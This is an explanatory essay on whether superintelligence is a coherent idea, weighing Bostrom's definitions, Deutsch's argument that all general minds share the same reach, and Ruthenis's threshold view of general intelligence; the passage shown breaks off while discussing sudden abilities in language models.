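# Is superintelligence a coherent idea? Thresholds, degrees and the psychometric evidence on general intelligence

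## The question and its terms

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of mind, in most accounts a machine, that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Einstein understood things that no one could teach a chimpanzee, and writers who think superintelligence is possible often explain it by suggesting that some mind might surpass Einstein by as much as he surpassed the chimpanzee. Some critics hold that a mind either has general intelligence (the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many domains, including new ones) or lacks it, so no mind could surpass humans by as much as humans surpass apes. Others hold that minds differ in too many ways for "smarter than human" to have a clear meaning.

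Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, drew the comparison as a line. The everyday scale of intelligence runs from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky's line starts with the mouse, then the chimpanzee, then the village idiot with Einstein close beside, all near the left end, and continues to the right. Yudkowsky puts the two humans close together because any two humans have brains of nearly the same design, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far over to the right, but he did not dispute the line itself. Critics of superintelligence go further, with some denying that the right-hand stretch holds anything different in kind from a human mind and others denying that there is a line at all.

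### What the word means

The idea is about fifty years older than the book that made the word "superintelligence" familiar. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The coherence of the definition matters largely because Good's forecast depends on a machine that meets it.

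The philosopher Nick Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) described a general intelligence far better than the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". Most later writers use the wording from his 2014 book of the same name, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes: a superintelligence is an intellect whose performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Unlike Good's definition, which required a machine that outperforms humans at everything, Bostrom's later definition covers any intellect, including biological ones, and allows for a few domains in which humans remain better.

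All of these definitions require breadth. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, calls a system "savant" if it is superhuman in narrow applications but far below people elsewhere.

Bostrom's definition is also vague in at least two places ("greatly" and "virtually all"), but that alone is a minor problem, since people use vague words like "tall" without trouble. The phrase "domains of interest" is a bigger problem, because somebody has to choose the domains. Still, the definition requires only a comparison in each domain, without a number or a scale. Showing that intelligence has no single scale therefore does not by itself show that nothing could be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

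### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a computer emulation of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. Bostrom's example is a planet with Earth's technology and a million times its population. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

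*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, draws a parallel with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. It is easy to say what it would mean for a mind to run ten times as fast, or for ten times as many people to work on a problem, but much less clear what it would mean for a mind's quality to be ten times as high.

Bostrom concedes that the notion of quality superintelligence is murky, because nobody has met a mind above the top of the human range, so he starts by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees lack complex language and plan poorly over long periods, and neither slow thinking nor small numbers fully explains these limits. Even intensively trained chimpanzees do not acquire most of the abilities of people in a small, isolated band of hunter-gatherers. A quality superintelligence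 would exceed humans by at least as much as humans exceed these animals. Bostrom also considers people with narrow deficits. Someone with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune but is otherwise normal, which suggests that some human talents depend on specialised brain circuitry. There may then be other talents that all humans lack without noticing, because no human has the circuitry for them.

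Of the three forms, only quality is seriously disputed as a concept. Even the sceptics readily accept speed. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked the physicist why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch began by granting that one mind can be faster than another or have more memory, and added that people could use the same technology to catch up. The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), but the same essay lists more than two dozen minds that would be superior to ours in some way. The first is a human-like mind that answers faster, which Kelly describes as the easiest to imagine, and later entries include superminds made up of millions of lesser minds.

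The objections don't apply to gains in speed or numbers, because we can call the result more capable without weighing a gain in one talent against a loss in another. A faster copy of a person can do everything the person can do, but sooner, and a larger population keeps the skills of the smaller one. Whether anyone could build either, and how much extra people would help with a given problem, are practical questions that don't affect whether the concepts are coherent.

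Deutsch and Kelly object to the idea of quality superintelligence for different reasons. Deutsch rejects a suggestion he attributes to the astronomer Martin Rees, that extraterrestrials might comprehend something beyond quantum mechanics that humans never could, much as apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics. He argues that a human is already what he calls a universal explainer, a mind able to create and understand any explanation that can exist. Kelly thinks a mind that solved problems beyond us would be different from ours, but that "smarter" is the wrong word for the difference.

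### Three separate questions

People who argue about superintelligence often treat three separate questions as one: whether general intelligence has a threshold, whether minds can be ranked on one scale, and whether intelligence can exceed the human level.

On the threshold view, a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it, while on the rival graded view, minds have it to different degrees. The threshold view does not rule out superintelligence, even if humans are already past the threshold, because it leaves open how minds past that point may differ. Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, holds that general intelligence is binary and also that machines which have it could come to outclass humanity. On this account, two generally intelligent minds can still differ in, for example, how much computing power their general reasoning can use.

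Minds can be ranked by intelligence if, for any two of them, it makes sense to say that one is more intelligent or that they are equal. The idea of an intelligence explosion seems to require such a ranking. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe, a curve of intelligence rising over time must have intelligence on its vertical axis, and an axis is an ordering. They reject any single ordering as arbitrary, but still hold that general intelligence is very much a matter of degree, along an enormous number of dimensions at once.

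Even a perfect ranking of intelligence would not show how much room there is above the human level. Temperature has one agreed scale, for example, and that scale stops at absolute zero. Kelly asks why humans could not already be at the maximum of intelligence, or just below it, and even someone who believed in a single scale would have to take that question seriously.

Keeping these questions separate also matters when interpreting the evidence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this overlap with a statistic called the g factor. This finding bears on whether humans can be ranked against one another. Ranking a human against an octopus or a computer requires much more argument, and any claim about what lies above the best human requires a separate argument.

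### Reach and performance

Much of the disagreement comes from two senses of what a mind "can" do. Reach is what a mind could understand or do given unlimited time and memory. Performance is what it does with the time, memory and knowledge it has.

Learning a language shows the difference between reach and performance. In conversation with Patel, Deutsch mentions Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he does not want it enough to do the work of learning it. In a Beijing shop, a local child would perform far better than Hall. But nothing about Hall's brain prevents him from learning Mandarin, and he probably would learn it if circumstances forced him to emigrate, as Deutsch's own relatives learned languages they had never meant to speak.

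A public argument in December 2025 involved this distinction, although neither side used these words. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, denied that general intelligence exists. He said human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they explore the tree of possible moves too slowly and cannot hold enough of it in memory. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied that brains are extremely general, since a system with their kind of architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Both could be right, because LeCun's chess example is about performance and Hassabis's reply is about reach.

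LeCun has since made the case in a paper with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want researchers to give up generality as a goal and aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. They support this with a map of competing definitions of artificial general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, one axis of the map runs between what a system can learn and what it can do. This is close to the distinction between reach and performance, but not identical, because learning in practice also takes time and memory.

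The comparison between Einstein and the chimpanzee can be about performance or reach. A mind that outperformed Einstein could do in a week what would take him several lifetimes, and hardly anyone calls that idea incoherent. A mind with greater reach could understand things that Einstein never would, even with endless time, unlimited paper and a patient teacher. Deutsch denies that such a mind is possible. Kelly accepts that all thinking is equivalent "if you ignore time" but thinks this hardly matters, because no real mind can ignore time.

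The definitions mostly concern performance, and Bostrom's uses that word. His quality form is harder to classify, since the comparison with animals suggests a difference in reach. But *Superintelligence 5* summarises the quality form as the ability to carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do "in practice", which is a weaker condition than being unable to do them in principle. A problem that would take the whole human race a billion years to solve is within human reach but beyond human ability in practice. A quality superintelligence in this weaker sense could therefore exist even if Deutsch is right about reach.

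Bostrom uses the word "reach" in a different sense. A mind's direct reach is what it can do by its own efforts, and its indirect reach includes whatever it could do by first building other kinds of mind. On Bostrom's account, all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. Humans also have that indirect reach if they can eventually build any of the three.

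### The main positions

| Position | Who holds it | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold with nothing above it | Deutsch | A mind either can create and understand every possible explanation or it cannot, and all the minds that can have the same reach. |
| A threshold with room above it | Ruthenis | General intelligence is all or nothing, but some minds that have it could be far more capable than humans. |
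| Degrees on one scale | Bostrom, Yudkowsky | Minds run, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent, and the scale continues far beyond humans. |
| Many dimensions with no single scale | Kelly, LeCun, Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Minds have different strengths and weaknesses, and no single scale of general intelligence does justice to them. |

Some of these people fit their row better than others. LeCun says that human intelligence is specialised, which is not quite the same as saying that minds cannot be ranked. Bostrom's scale is rough, because the three forms of superintelligence would be good at different tasks. Yudkowsky is the hardest to place. The 2008 essay puts mice, chimpanzees and people on one line, but Ruthenis counts Yudkowsky among those who expect a sharp jump in ability once a machine becomes generally intelligent. Ruthenis traces that expectation to a belief in a threshold,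 but adds that this is a personal reading and that Yudkowsky may not accept it.

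## Deutsch's argument that all general minds have the same reach

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded quantum computing, has made the best-known argument that no mind could understand anything that humans could never understand. He presented it in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and repeated much of it in his 2022 interview with Patel. The argument is about reach, not performance, so it allows that a machine might think faster or remember more than Einstein.

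In the book, Deutsch is answering Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may lie beyond human brains. His answer has one part about hardware and another about software, and it comes to roughly this:

1. A human brain is Turing-complete, so it can run any computer program, given enough time and memory.
2. No physical object can compute anything that a Turing-complete machine cannot. The hardware of two general minds can therefore differ only in speed and memory.
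3. People can make up any shortfall in speed or memory by using the same technology as the other mind.
4. If another mind could understand things that humans could not understand even with all this help, part of the world would be inexplicable. Believing in such a part of the world amounts to believing in the supernatural.
5. So all minds that can create explanations have the same reach.

Most of the controversy is about augmentation and the supernatural. The claims about Turing-completeness are closer to standard computer science but need some explaining.

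### Turing-completeness

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on an endless paper tape divided into squares. It reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which rule it uses next. Machines with different tables do different tasks. Turing showed that a single machine can do the work of any other if its tape contains the other machine's table and data. That machine is universal, and anything that can imitate it is Turing-complete.

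Very simple hardware can be Turing-complete. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch mentions that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. Manufacturers used to build circuits that could only run a washing machine, until general-purpose chips became so cheap that it cost less to program one.

To show that brains are universal computers, Deutsch pointed out on the podcast *Strange Loop* that people can simulate a universal Turing machine by doing mental arithmetic, so they must have at least that much computing power. He added that they cannot have more, because no model of computation is more powerful. This second claim goes beyond Turing's mathematics, since it implies that nature contains no process that a universal computer could not simulate. Deutsch did some of the main work behind it, and he told Naval (2024), in *The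 Deutsch Files III*, that he has proved that if quantum theory is true, Turing's conjecture is true in physics.

This also gives Deutsch an answer to Bostrom's suggestion that other minds might have special circuits for talents that all humans lack. He asks Patel to imagine someone born without whatever part of the brain produces love, or mathematical insight. That part affects the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemical concentrations. An artificial device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job, and the person could then feel love. The same should hold for a talent no human has ever had, although people would lack it until somebody designed and fitted the device.

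### Why Deutsch needs a second kind of universality

Computational universality alone can't show that all general minds have the same reach, because washing machines have it too. Deutsch makes the same point on *Strange Loop*, where he says that people, chess engines and language models all run on hardware of the same level and are distinguished by their programs. A chess engine will never explain the tides, however long it runs. Two minds on equally universal hardware could therefore still differ in reach if one ran a better program.

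Deutsch also relies on explanatory universality, the property of programs that makes a mind a universal explainer. In conversation with Naval, he says that being universal means we can get to any idea and criticise it. He contrasts this with biological evolution, which moves in small steps and needs every intermediate organism to survive. Evolution will never produce a system for deflecting asteroids, because dangerous asteroids come only once every few million years, too rarely to exert steady selection pressure. An engineer, however, can consider making an aeroplane's wings out of paper and reject the idea without building the aeroplane.

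Deutsch expects this ability to be all or nothing and to arrive in a jump, much as computing jumped from special-purpose circuits to general-purpose machines. But he presents this as a guess. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he allows that there might be levels of universality between a thinking machine and a universal explainer, and tentatively sets them aside because he knows of no plausible argument for them.

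Another of Deutsch's views makes the guess harder to support. He thinks that nobody yet understands, even in principle, what kind of program creates explanations. He also told Naval that it is impossible to prove anything about artificial general intelligence (AGI, which for him means a machine capable of everything human minds can do) without a theory of it. The guess that all such programs have the same reach is itself a claim about AGI, so by his own account it can't yet be proved. This would not trouble Deutsch, who regards all knowledge as conjecture, but it leaves his claim about explanation with much less support than his claim about computation.

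In Walker's dialogue, Deutsch says that an AGI is the most a program could possibly be, because no program can exceed the computational abilities of a universal Turing machine. This argument sets a limit for every mind but doesn't show that human minds have already reached it, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

### Finite brains and borrowed hardware

No physical object, including a brain, is strictly Turing-complete, because a universal Turing machine has an endless tape. Deutsch accepts this but thinks it makes little difference. In Walker's dialogue, he told the psychologist Steven Pinker that his own computer has finite memory and will eventually break down, yet behaves exactly like a universal machine as long as it stays within those limits.

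People can also add memory when they need it. On *Strange Loop*, Gustav Söderström of Spotify asked how very small brains, constrained by evolution, could understand absolutely anything. Deutsch replied that pencil and paper, or a computer, solves that problem. He likes to quote the remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I," which he attributes to Einstein.

Some limits would apply to every mind, so they don't threaten the argument. The universe may contain a finite amount of matter for building computers, which would restrict machines as much as people. Mathematicians have proved that some questions are undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can answer them, and a machine would have no such procedure either. Deutsch told Patel that even if the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists could still understand its properties, though they couldn't calculate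 its values and so couldn't make some predictions.

Limits that differ between minds are a bigger problem for the argument. Patel doubted that anyone could expand the speed and memory of human brains easily or without limit. Deutsch usually replies that a fast AGI is just an AGI with a fast computer, and that a human can have a fast computer too.

But a fast computer doesn't make its user think faster. A mathematician whose computer checks a billion cases a second still has to read the results and decide what to check next at human speed. To keep up with an AGI that did all its thinking on fast chips, she would need chips that did her thinking too, and nobody has built those. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a critique of Deutsch, argues that such radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence, so it could not show what human minds were capable of all along.

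If a person could go through the changes gradually and remain the same person, I don't think this last objection refutes the argument about reach.

Accepting the reply about augmentation means giving up equality of performance. If people need new hardware to keep pace, those without it will fall behind, perhaps very far behind. Pinker made a modest version of this point to Deutsch when he said that nobody should try to play video games on the chip from a washing machine. Deutsch remembered programming his first video game on a Z80, a simple chip of that sort, but agreed that today's games need specialised graphics hardware.

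### A trillion steps by hand

A large language model shows how wide the gap can be between two universal computers. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter (a number learned in training) for each word or piece of a word it writes. A model that uses 500 billion parameters at a time therefore performs about a trillion operations to write one short word. Each operation is a multiplication or an addition, which a person could do with a pencil.

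Suppose someone does one operation every second and never sleeps. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the trillion operations for the first word would take about 32,000 years, and a reply of 300 short words would take almost ten million. At 5,000 numbers to a sheet, the parameters would fill 100 million sheets of paper, a stack about ten kilometres high. If the person made one mistake in every million steps, the calculation for the first word would contain a million mistakes, so checking would add thousands of years.

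None of this contradicts Deutsch. The person with the pencil can compute whatever the model computes, and Deutsch agrees that speed and memory limit what people can do in practice. He told Patel that there are many travelling salesman problems (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) that we could not solve in the age of the universe.

But equal reach of this kind is almost no guide to which mind will solve a problem first. The sociologist of science Harry Collins doubts that AI can do frontier science. Yet in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he accepts that in closed settings, such as games with fixed rules, computers can make discoveries that humans cannot, because humans lack the speed and endurance. Deutsch would say that humans could make those discoveries in principle, but that is little help to a person competing with the computer.

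Deutsch has two reasons for thinking that an AGI's advantages would be smaller than such figures suggest. The first is that much knowledge depends on experiments. On *Strange Loop*, he gives the example of an astronomer who has to wait three years for a satellite to collect data, however fast her hardware is. This constrains science more than mathematics, where Deutsch agrees that someone who thinks ten times as fast will do ten times as much thinking.

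The other reason concerns copies. The podcast's host, Joel Hellermark, asked whether a billion minds of Deutsch's ability would be a massive advantage for humanity. Deutsch thought that two might be an advantage, but that exact copies would compete for the same dream job, whereas people are valuable because they differ. This is less convincing, because two copies could start on different problems on their first day, and their experiences would then make them increasingly different.

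Equal reach does matter to whether people could ever understand what a more capable machine had found out. They could if Deutsch is right, given enough time and help. If he is wrong, they might never understand some of the machine's explanations, however long they studied.

### Truths closed to human minds

After 32,000 years, the person with the pencil would have the model's next word but might have no idea why it was that word. She wouldn't even need to know the language. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a thought experiment about a man who speaks no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for arranging the characters. Searle concluded that the man understands nothing of the conversation. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, but even if it does, the man himself still doesn't.

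In the same way, a human might carry out every step of an alien's reasoning without understanding any of it. Deutsch doesn't deny this. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he separately considers the possibility that "mere automation" could not make up for our failure to understand, and responds with the argument about the supernatural.

The philosopher Colin McGinn named this possibility cognitive closure in 1989. A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. McGinn thought that humans are closed to the explanation of consciousness. He argued that introspection gives us concepts of experience and the senses give us concepts of the brain, but neither can give us the concept that connects the two. The linguist Noam Chomsky draws a related distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are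 not. Rats can learn to run many mazes, but not one that requires them to turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky sees no reason why humans, who are also animals, should be free of such limits.

Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, a response to the book, agrees with Rees for much the same reason: we evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes or protein folding. The article also cites quantum mechanics as a sign that physics is already reaching the limits of our understanding, since physicists accepted the theory because it works, not because it makes sense.

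Deutsch answers the point about evolution on *Strange Loop*, where he says that creativity evolved because it helped people pick up cultural knowledge by guessing what someone else's behaviour was for. In his account, people rarely used it to think of something new, such as a better way to make a campfire, and physics came much later. If this is right, what an ability evolved to do is a poor guide to what it can do. Deutsch also thinks quantum mechanics makes perfect sense on the many-worlds interpretation, in which everything that could happen does happen in some universe. Few physicists find this interpretation as compelling as he does, but their disagreement hardly shows that nobody will ever understand the theory.

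Deutsch objects to closure in general because it puts part of the world beyond explanation. Once we allow a realm that only superhuman minds can explain, he argues, we might as well have kept the Greek gods. In a more careful version of the argument, he told Patel that anyone who says something is impossible must explain why. Mathematicians have done this for undecidable questions. The bare suggestion that some truths may be beyond us comes with no such explanation, and Deutsch thinks it deserves no more attention than the suggestion that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago. He acknowledges that his view is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it.

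Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural fails. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum mechanics, but it isn't supernatural. McGinn likewise thought that the link between brain and experience is an ordinary natural fact, which a different sort of mind might be able to understand. A truth that humans cannot grasp is inexplicable to everyone only if humans can grasp every explanation there is, which is what Deutsch is trying to establish. Deutsch is right to ask for an explanation of such limits, and Rees's brief remark doesn't provide much of one. McGinn does give a reason why our concepts have the limits they do, which is the kind of explanation Deutsch asks for, even if it may be a bad one.

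Changing the brain might get around closure, but Deutsch guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons would let it run a human mind. If rewiring by others counts, then apes already have the same reach as people. To avoid that result, Deutsch has to say that people can get to any new concept through their own learning. The evidence for this is the many things people have explained, often remote from anything their ancestors needed to survive. This is good evidence that human reach is very wide, but it can't show that human reach is unlimited, since nobody could list the explanations that humans are unable to think of.

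### "Super-equipped" minds

A 2026 essay comes close to Deutsch's conclusion by a different argument. Its author wants to replace the word "superintelligence" with "super-equipped intelligence", because the researchers who warn about superintelligence mostly describe faster processing, larger memories and instant sharing between copies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, points out that each second neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times, while silicon runs through billions of cycles. The author replies that greater speed does not make a new kind of intelligence, just as a dragster is faster than a bicycle without being a new kind of transport.

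This rests on a theory that intelligence consists of resolving incoherence under constraint, and that there are exactly eight ways to do it. On this theory, a mind that had all eight working as well as possible could still gain speed or scale, but it could not acquire a ninth. The author concedes that the theory might be wrong, but says a ninth way is impossible to conceive. This is weak evidence, because if human minds were closed to a ninth way of thinking, we would expect humans to be unable to conceive of it.

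The new label is reasonable for what Bostrom calls speed and collective superintelligence. It doesn't make those ideas incoherent, because Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and a well-equipped mind could satisfy that definition. The author doesn't find such minds reassuring either, since an ordinary error in a system that controls a power grid could do enormous damage before anyone noticed.

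The essay also proposes a test for intelligence, which is whether a machine could explain its output to a human who had enough time and background. If it could not do so even in principle, the essay argues, the output would not be superior intelligence and might just be noise. The essay compares the machine to a mathematician who writes a proof that no other mathematician can follow, and who has therefore failed to communicate a proof.

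The result of the test depends on what "explain in principle" means. If a human only has to follow each step, with no limit on time, the person with the pencil can follow anything a computer does, and no computer's output could fail the test. If the human has to understand the output within a lifetime, the test gives the wrong answer in many cases. Computers have worked out chess endings in which the winning side needs more than 500 moves, and grandmasters cannot say what most of those moves are for, but the moves win, which noise would not do. A computer could similarly confirm every line of a proof too long for anyone to read.

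Chimpanzees cannot understand how people make vaccines, but nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that vaccines are products of intelligence. A defender of Deutsch's argument might reply that humans, unlike chimpanzees, are general minds and can therefore understand any explanation, but this assumes what Deutsch set out to prove.

People may be able to follow superhuman work in some subjects but not others. David Manheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, contrasts a superintelligence whose complexity has some bound with one that scales to levels people cannot understand. He thinks chess looks bounded, because people can see what AlphaZero, a superhuman program, is doing even when its style is alien. He is less sure about Go. Move 37, a famous move by the program AlphaGo, might have been beyond human understanding or just a new style that players could learn. Mathematicians have so far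 been able to study proofs found by AI, but they may not be able to study later ones.

### Altman's question about quantum gravity

On 24 September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. According to Telecomlive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*, Mathias Döpfner interviewed him on stage and asked about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*. Döpfner then surprised Altman by bringing Deutsch into the conversation live from Oxford.

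Altman asked Deutsch whether figuring out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, would show that a future model, GPT-8, was an AGI. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes a version of the question in which the model could also tell the story of how it did this and why it chose that problem, although the result would still look like a language model's output. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes."

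Windows Central objected that a model might solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. For Deutsch, however, the story behind the solution matters as much as the solution. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his explanation that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and that science begins with seeing a problem and guessing at explanations. In his view, a machine that did this would be a universal explainer, could not be confined to physics, and would have the same reach as the physicists who read its theory. Altman's example doesn't test the claim of equal reach, because it assumes that the machine can tell people how it found the answer. The hard case for Deutsch would be a correct theory of quantum gravity that no physicist could ever understand.

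Deutsch's answer to Altman is also hard to reconcile with what he said on *Strange Loop*. Asked there what would be a sign of progress towards AGI, he said it would be a theory, in a book or paper, rather than anything in the machine. The theory would explain what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it. He also said that language models are moving in almost the opposite direction from AGI. Yet in Berlin he accepted that a language model's account of its own work could persuade him, even without such a theory.

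On 30 July 2026, Deutsch led a discussion of the limits of language models in TCS's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* series. The host of Audible's February 2026 podcast *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* describes him as believing that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans. Equal reach would not be enough to justify that belief. The danger from a mind also depends on what it wants and how quickly it can act, so Deutsch would need to show that people will have access to the same hardware in time to use it.

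## A threshold that leaves room for superintelligence

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, believes in a threshold, as Deutsch does, but expects machines that cross it to far surpass humans. Ruthenis gives reasons for both beliefs in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*.

The argument starts with two analogies. The first is Turing-completeness, which shows that some capabilities are all or nothing. A programming language in which the number of repetitions of every loop must be set in advance cannot express some calculations that an ordinary language can, however fast the hardware.

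Ruthenis suggests that general intelligence might take the same form in every mind that has it, and uses probability theory as an analogy. If we want to express degrees of belief as numbers, and we require a few modest conditions, such as that two ways of reasoning from the same evidence give the same number, the rules of probability are essentially the only ones that work.

Ruthenis adds that humans can model any mathematical object and can group objects into larger ones. A chess player, for example, sees a series of moves as a strategy, and an economist sees many traders as a market. If everything in the world has a mathematical description, humans can comprehend anything, as Deutsch also believes. Any agent would need the same ability, because the world is too big to fit inside its mind. It has to work with simplified descriptions and can't know in advance what kind it will need next.

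Ruthenis offers the analogies only to make the idea seem less strange, and they do no more than that. The analogy from probability even counts against the idea, because there is one correct set of rules but people follow it to different degrees. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on days when it rains about 70% of the time follows the rules more closely than a gambler who feels that a win is due.

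### A planner that can use any concept

General intelligence has to involve more than Turing-completeness, since washing machines are Turing-complete. In the discussion under the post, Ruthenis says that a universally capable system needs a way to build a description of any environment and a planning algorithm that can use any of those descriptions. Ruthenis reserves the term "general intelligence" for the planning algorithm.

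Suppose you had completely forgotten noughts and crosses, and someone told you the rules and gave you an hour to think before you played a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects you to win easily. You might play practice games in your head, but you could work out from the rules alone that the centre square is good, since it lies on more lines than any other. Ruthenis says an animal has to eat a new fruit to learn whether it is good. A commenter replied that animals also learn by watching others and by forming abstractions, but lack the language anyone would need to explain a game to them.

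Ruthenis thinks this planning ability is all or nothing because it requires Turing-completeness, which is all or nothing. This doesn't follow. People must be alive to be healthy, but they are healthy to different degrees. A planner might accept every concept but make good plans with only a few of them. We could say it had crossed the threshold and still know little about what it could do.

### Unequal minds above the threshold

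According to Ruthenis, generally intelligent minds can differ in how much computing power they devote to general reasoning, how often they use it, whether instincts and habits override it, and how well they direct it. People who aren't concentrating hardly use general reasoning at all.

A commenter asked why a machine with general intelligence wouldn't be like a human. Ruthenis answered that nearly all humans have general intelligence, but their brains limit their computing power and give them little control over their instincts. Someone with a fear of spiders may know that a spider is harmless and still be unable to switch off the fear. Ruthenis sees no reason why a machine would stop at the same limits.

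Yudkowsky describes an AI that could rewrite its own thinking to write bug-free code, and calls it "more general" than humans. Ruthenis prefers to say that it has the same general intelligence but better access to the rest of its mind. To separate general intelligence from this access, Ruthenis imagines a second AI whose only job is to delete the programming skill whenever the first AI tries to create it. The pair would be worse at programming, but the first AI's general reasoning would be unchanged.

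A machine could therefore have the same reach as a human and still be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense if it reasoned faster, held more in mind and never lost concentration. To rule this out, someone would have to show that speed, memory and self-control can't rise far above human levels, and the existence of a threshold gives no reason to believe in such a limit.

Ruthenis also suspects that the first machine to cross the threshold might be strongly superintelligent almost immediately. Developers already give language models far more computing power than a minimal general intelligence would need, so the machine would have enormous resources from the start. This forecast depends on the language models of 2023 not having already crossed the threshold.

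### How low is the bar?

One commenter pointed out that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. In Rule 110, each cell in a row of black and white cells changes colour according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. With a suitable starting row, this system can perform any computation. There is no higher threshold of this kind, and improvements come from more memory and better programs. If general intelligence is similar, we may have built systems that crossed its threshold decades ago and not noticed anything special.

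The same commenter mentioned AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every computable model of its environment. No agent could be more general, but AIXI would need infinite computing power, and practical approximations to it have achieved much less than more specialised methods. Ruthenis replied that general reasoning helps only a system that already has a rich model of the world, which would explain why engineers haven't found it in simple systems. This reply is plausible, but it makes the threshold less important, because much of the gain then comes from the model of the world, which can grow by degrees.

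When asked what the world would look like without a threshold, Ruthenis said it would be much harder to understand. We might see octopuses carry out successful plans that no human could make sense of, whereas in fact people can work out why any animal does what it does. The commenter replied that animals and the rest of nature were incomprehensible at first, and that people came to understand them by accumulating knowledge over a long time. We also might not recognise a plan we couldn't understand, since it might look like luck.

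Another reader had trouble finding a standard for general intelligence that humans meet but most animals and language models don't. Humans fail if the standard requires the unlimited memory of a true Turing machine, but most animals and language models seem to pass if a limited ability to model the world in general is enough.

Others accepted that something sudden might happen but doubted that it required an all-or-nothing property. One commenter thought it strange to give GPT-4 a score of zero for general intelligence and suggested a comparison with the sum

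1 + r + r² + r³ + ... = 1/(1 − r).

We can read r as the average number of further ideas that each new idea directly leads to. When r is 0.5, one idea produces a chain of 2 ideas on average, counting itself. The total is 2.5 at 0.6, 5 at 0.8, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1. A steady rise in r therefore increases the total slowly at first and much faster as r nears 1.

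This model has a threshold, at r = 1, but it contradicts Ruthenis's claim that there is nothing in between. A system at 0.9 is measurably better than one at 0.5, and neither is at zero. The model also fits Ruthenis's explanation of the jump, that a system able to build new concepts out of its earlier ones can keep going without outside help. A commenter who granted that universality is binary still expected the quantities behind it to grow steadily, and doubted that this feedback loop would be much stronger than existing ones, such as AI helping researchers to build better AI. Ruthenis answered that thinking is faster than experimenting, so the new loop would be faster if existing data already contained enough evidence for many undiscovered laws.

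### Sudden abilities in language models

Ruthenis used language models as the test case. A model told that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 answers 2 when asked for 3 + vulpnftj. Ruthenis thought the model had a ready-made procedure for sums that accepted any variable name, and that it handled everything else similarly, with more abstract procedures for harder tasks. On this view, it had a great deal of what psychologists call crystallized intelligence (knowledge and skills already acquired) but "zero fluid intelligence" (reasoning about new problems). A commenter predicted that a good test would find modest fluid intelligence in the models of the time, and that later models would improve more or less continuously.

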